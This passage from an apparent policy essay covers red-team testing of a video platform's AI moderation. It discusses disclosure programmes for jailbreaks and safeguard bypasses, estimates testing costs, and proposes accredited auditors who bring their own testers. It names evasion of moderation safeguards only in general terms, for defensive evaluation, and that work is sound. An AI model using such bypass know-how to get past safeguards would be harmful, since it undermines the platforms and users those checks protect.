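People outside the company will also find weaknesses, and they need a way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies how they got past a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think programmes that pay for such reports, like those of OpenAI and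 Anthropic, could help. A video platform could run such a programme on its isolated copy. It would promise not to sue or ban anyone who followed the rules, pay for confirmed reports, and let the researcher publish a general account after it fixed the weakness.

### Cost and independent auditors

Each column of the table would take up to 1,600 hours of testing (20 × 5 × 16). At an assumed $60 an hour, a column would cost at most $96,000, and all 30 combinations of six harms and five languages would cost up to $2.9 million, not counting reviewers and engineers. A very large platform could afford this, though perhaps not after every change. It could test the most harmful combinations in full each time and rotate through the others, choosing a few at random so that its engineers couldn't prepare for a known schedule.

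Smaller services could share the expense of testing. If many of them bought the same moderation model, a laboratory could test it once and then check each customer's threshold, hash lists and removal process more briefly. Each customer would still need its own check, because even with a good model it could set the threshold too high or leave flagged videos in a queue.

Independent auditors would address the suspicion that a platform might pick weak testers or easy videos. The FIDO Alliance leaves testing to laboratories it has accredited, and scanner makers supply the equipment. For video, a regulator could accredit the auditors. They would draw the sample of violations, confirm that the frozen system matches the one in production, and have access to the complete logs. They would also bring in their own testers for perhaps a tenth of the assignments. If the platform's testers succeeded 5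 percent of the time and the auditors' testers 30 percent under the same budget, the platform would have to investigate the gap before publishing the lower figure. The DSA's yearly audits could include this exercise, but in Britain platforms would have to volunteer for now.

Even a well-funded test with good auditors can't rule out an evasion that nobody thought of. Vassilev and colleagues still consider such testing useful, because it can block many methods of evasion and make the rest demand more skill or patience than most would-be attackers have. They add that organisations may need other measures. For a video platform, these would include limits on new accounts, quick action on user reports, and repeated checks on videos that are gaining viewers.
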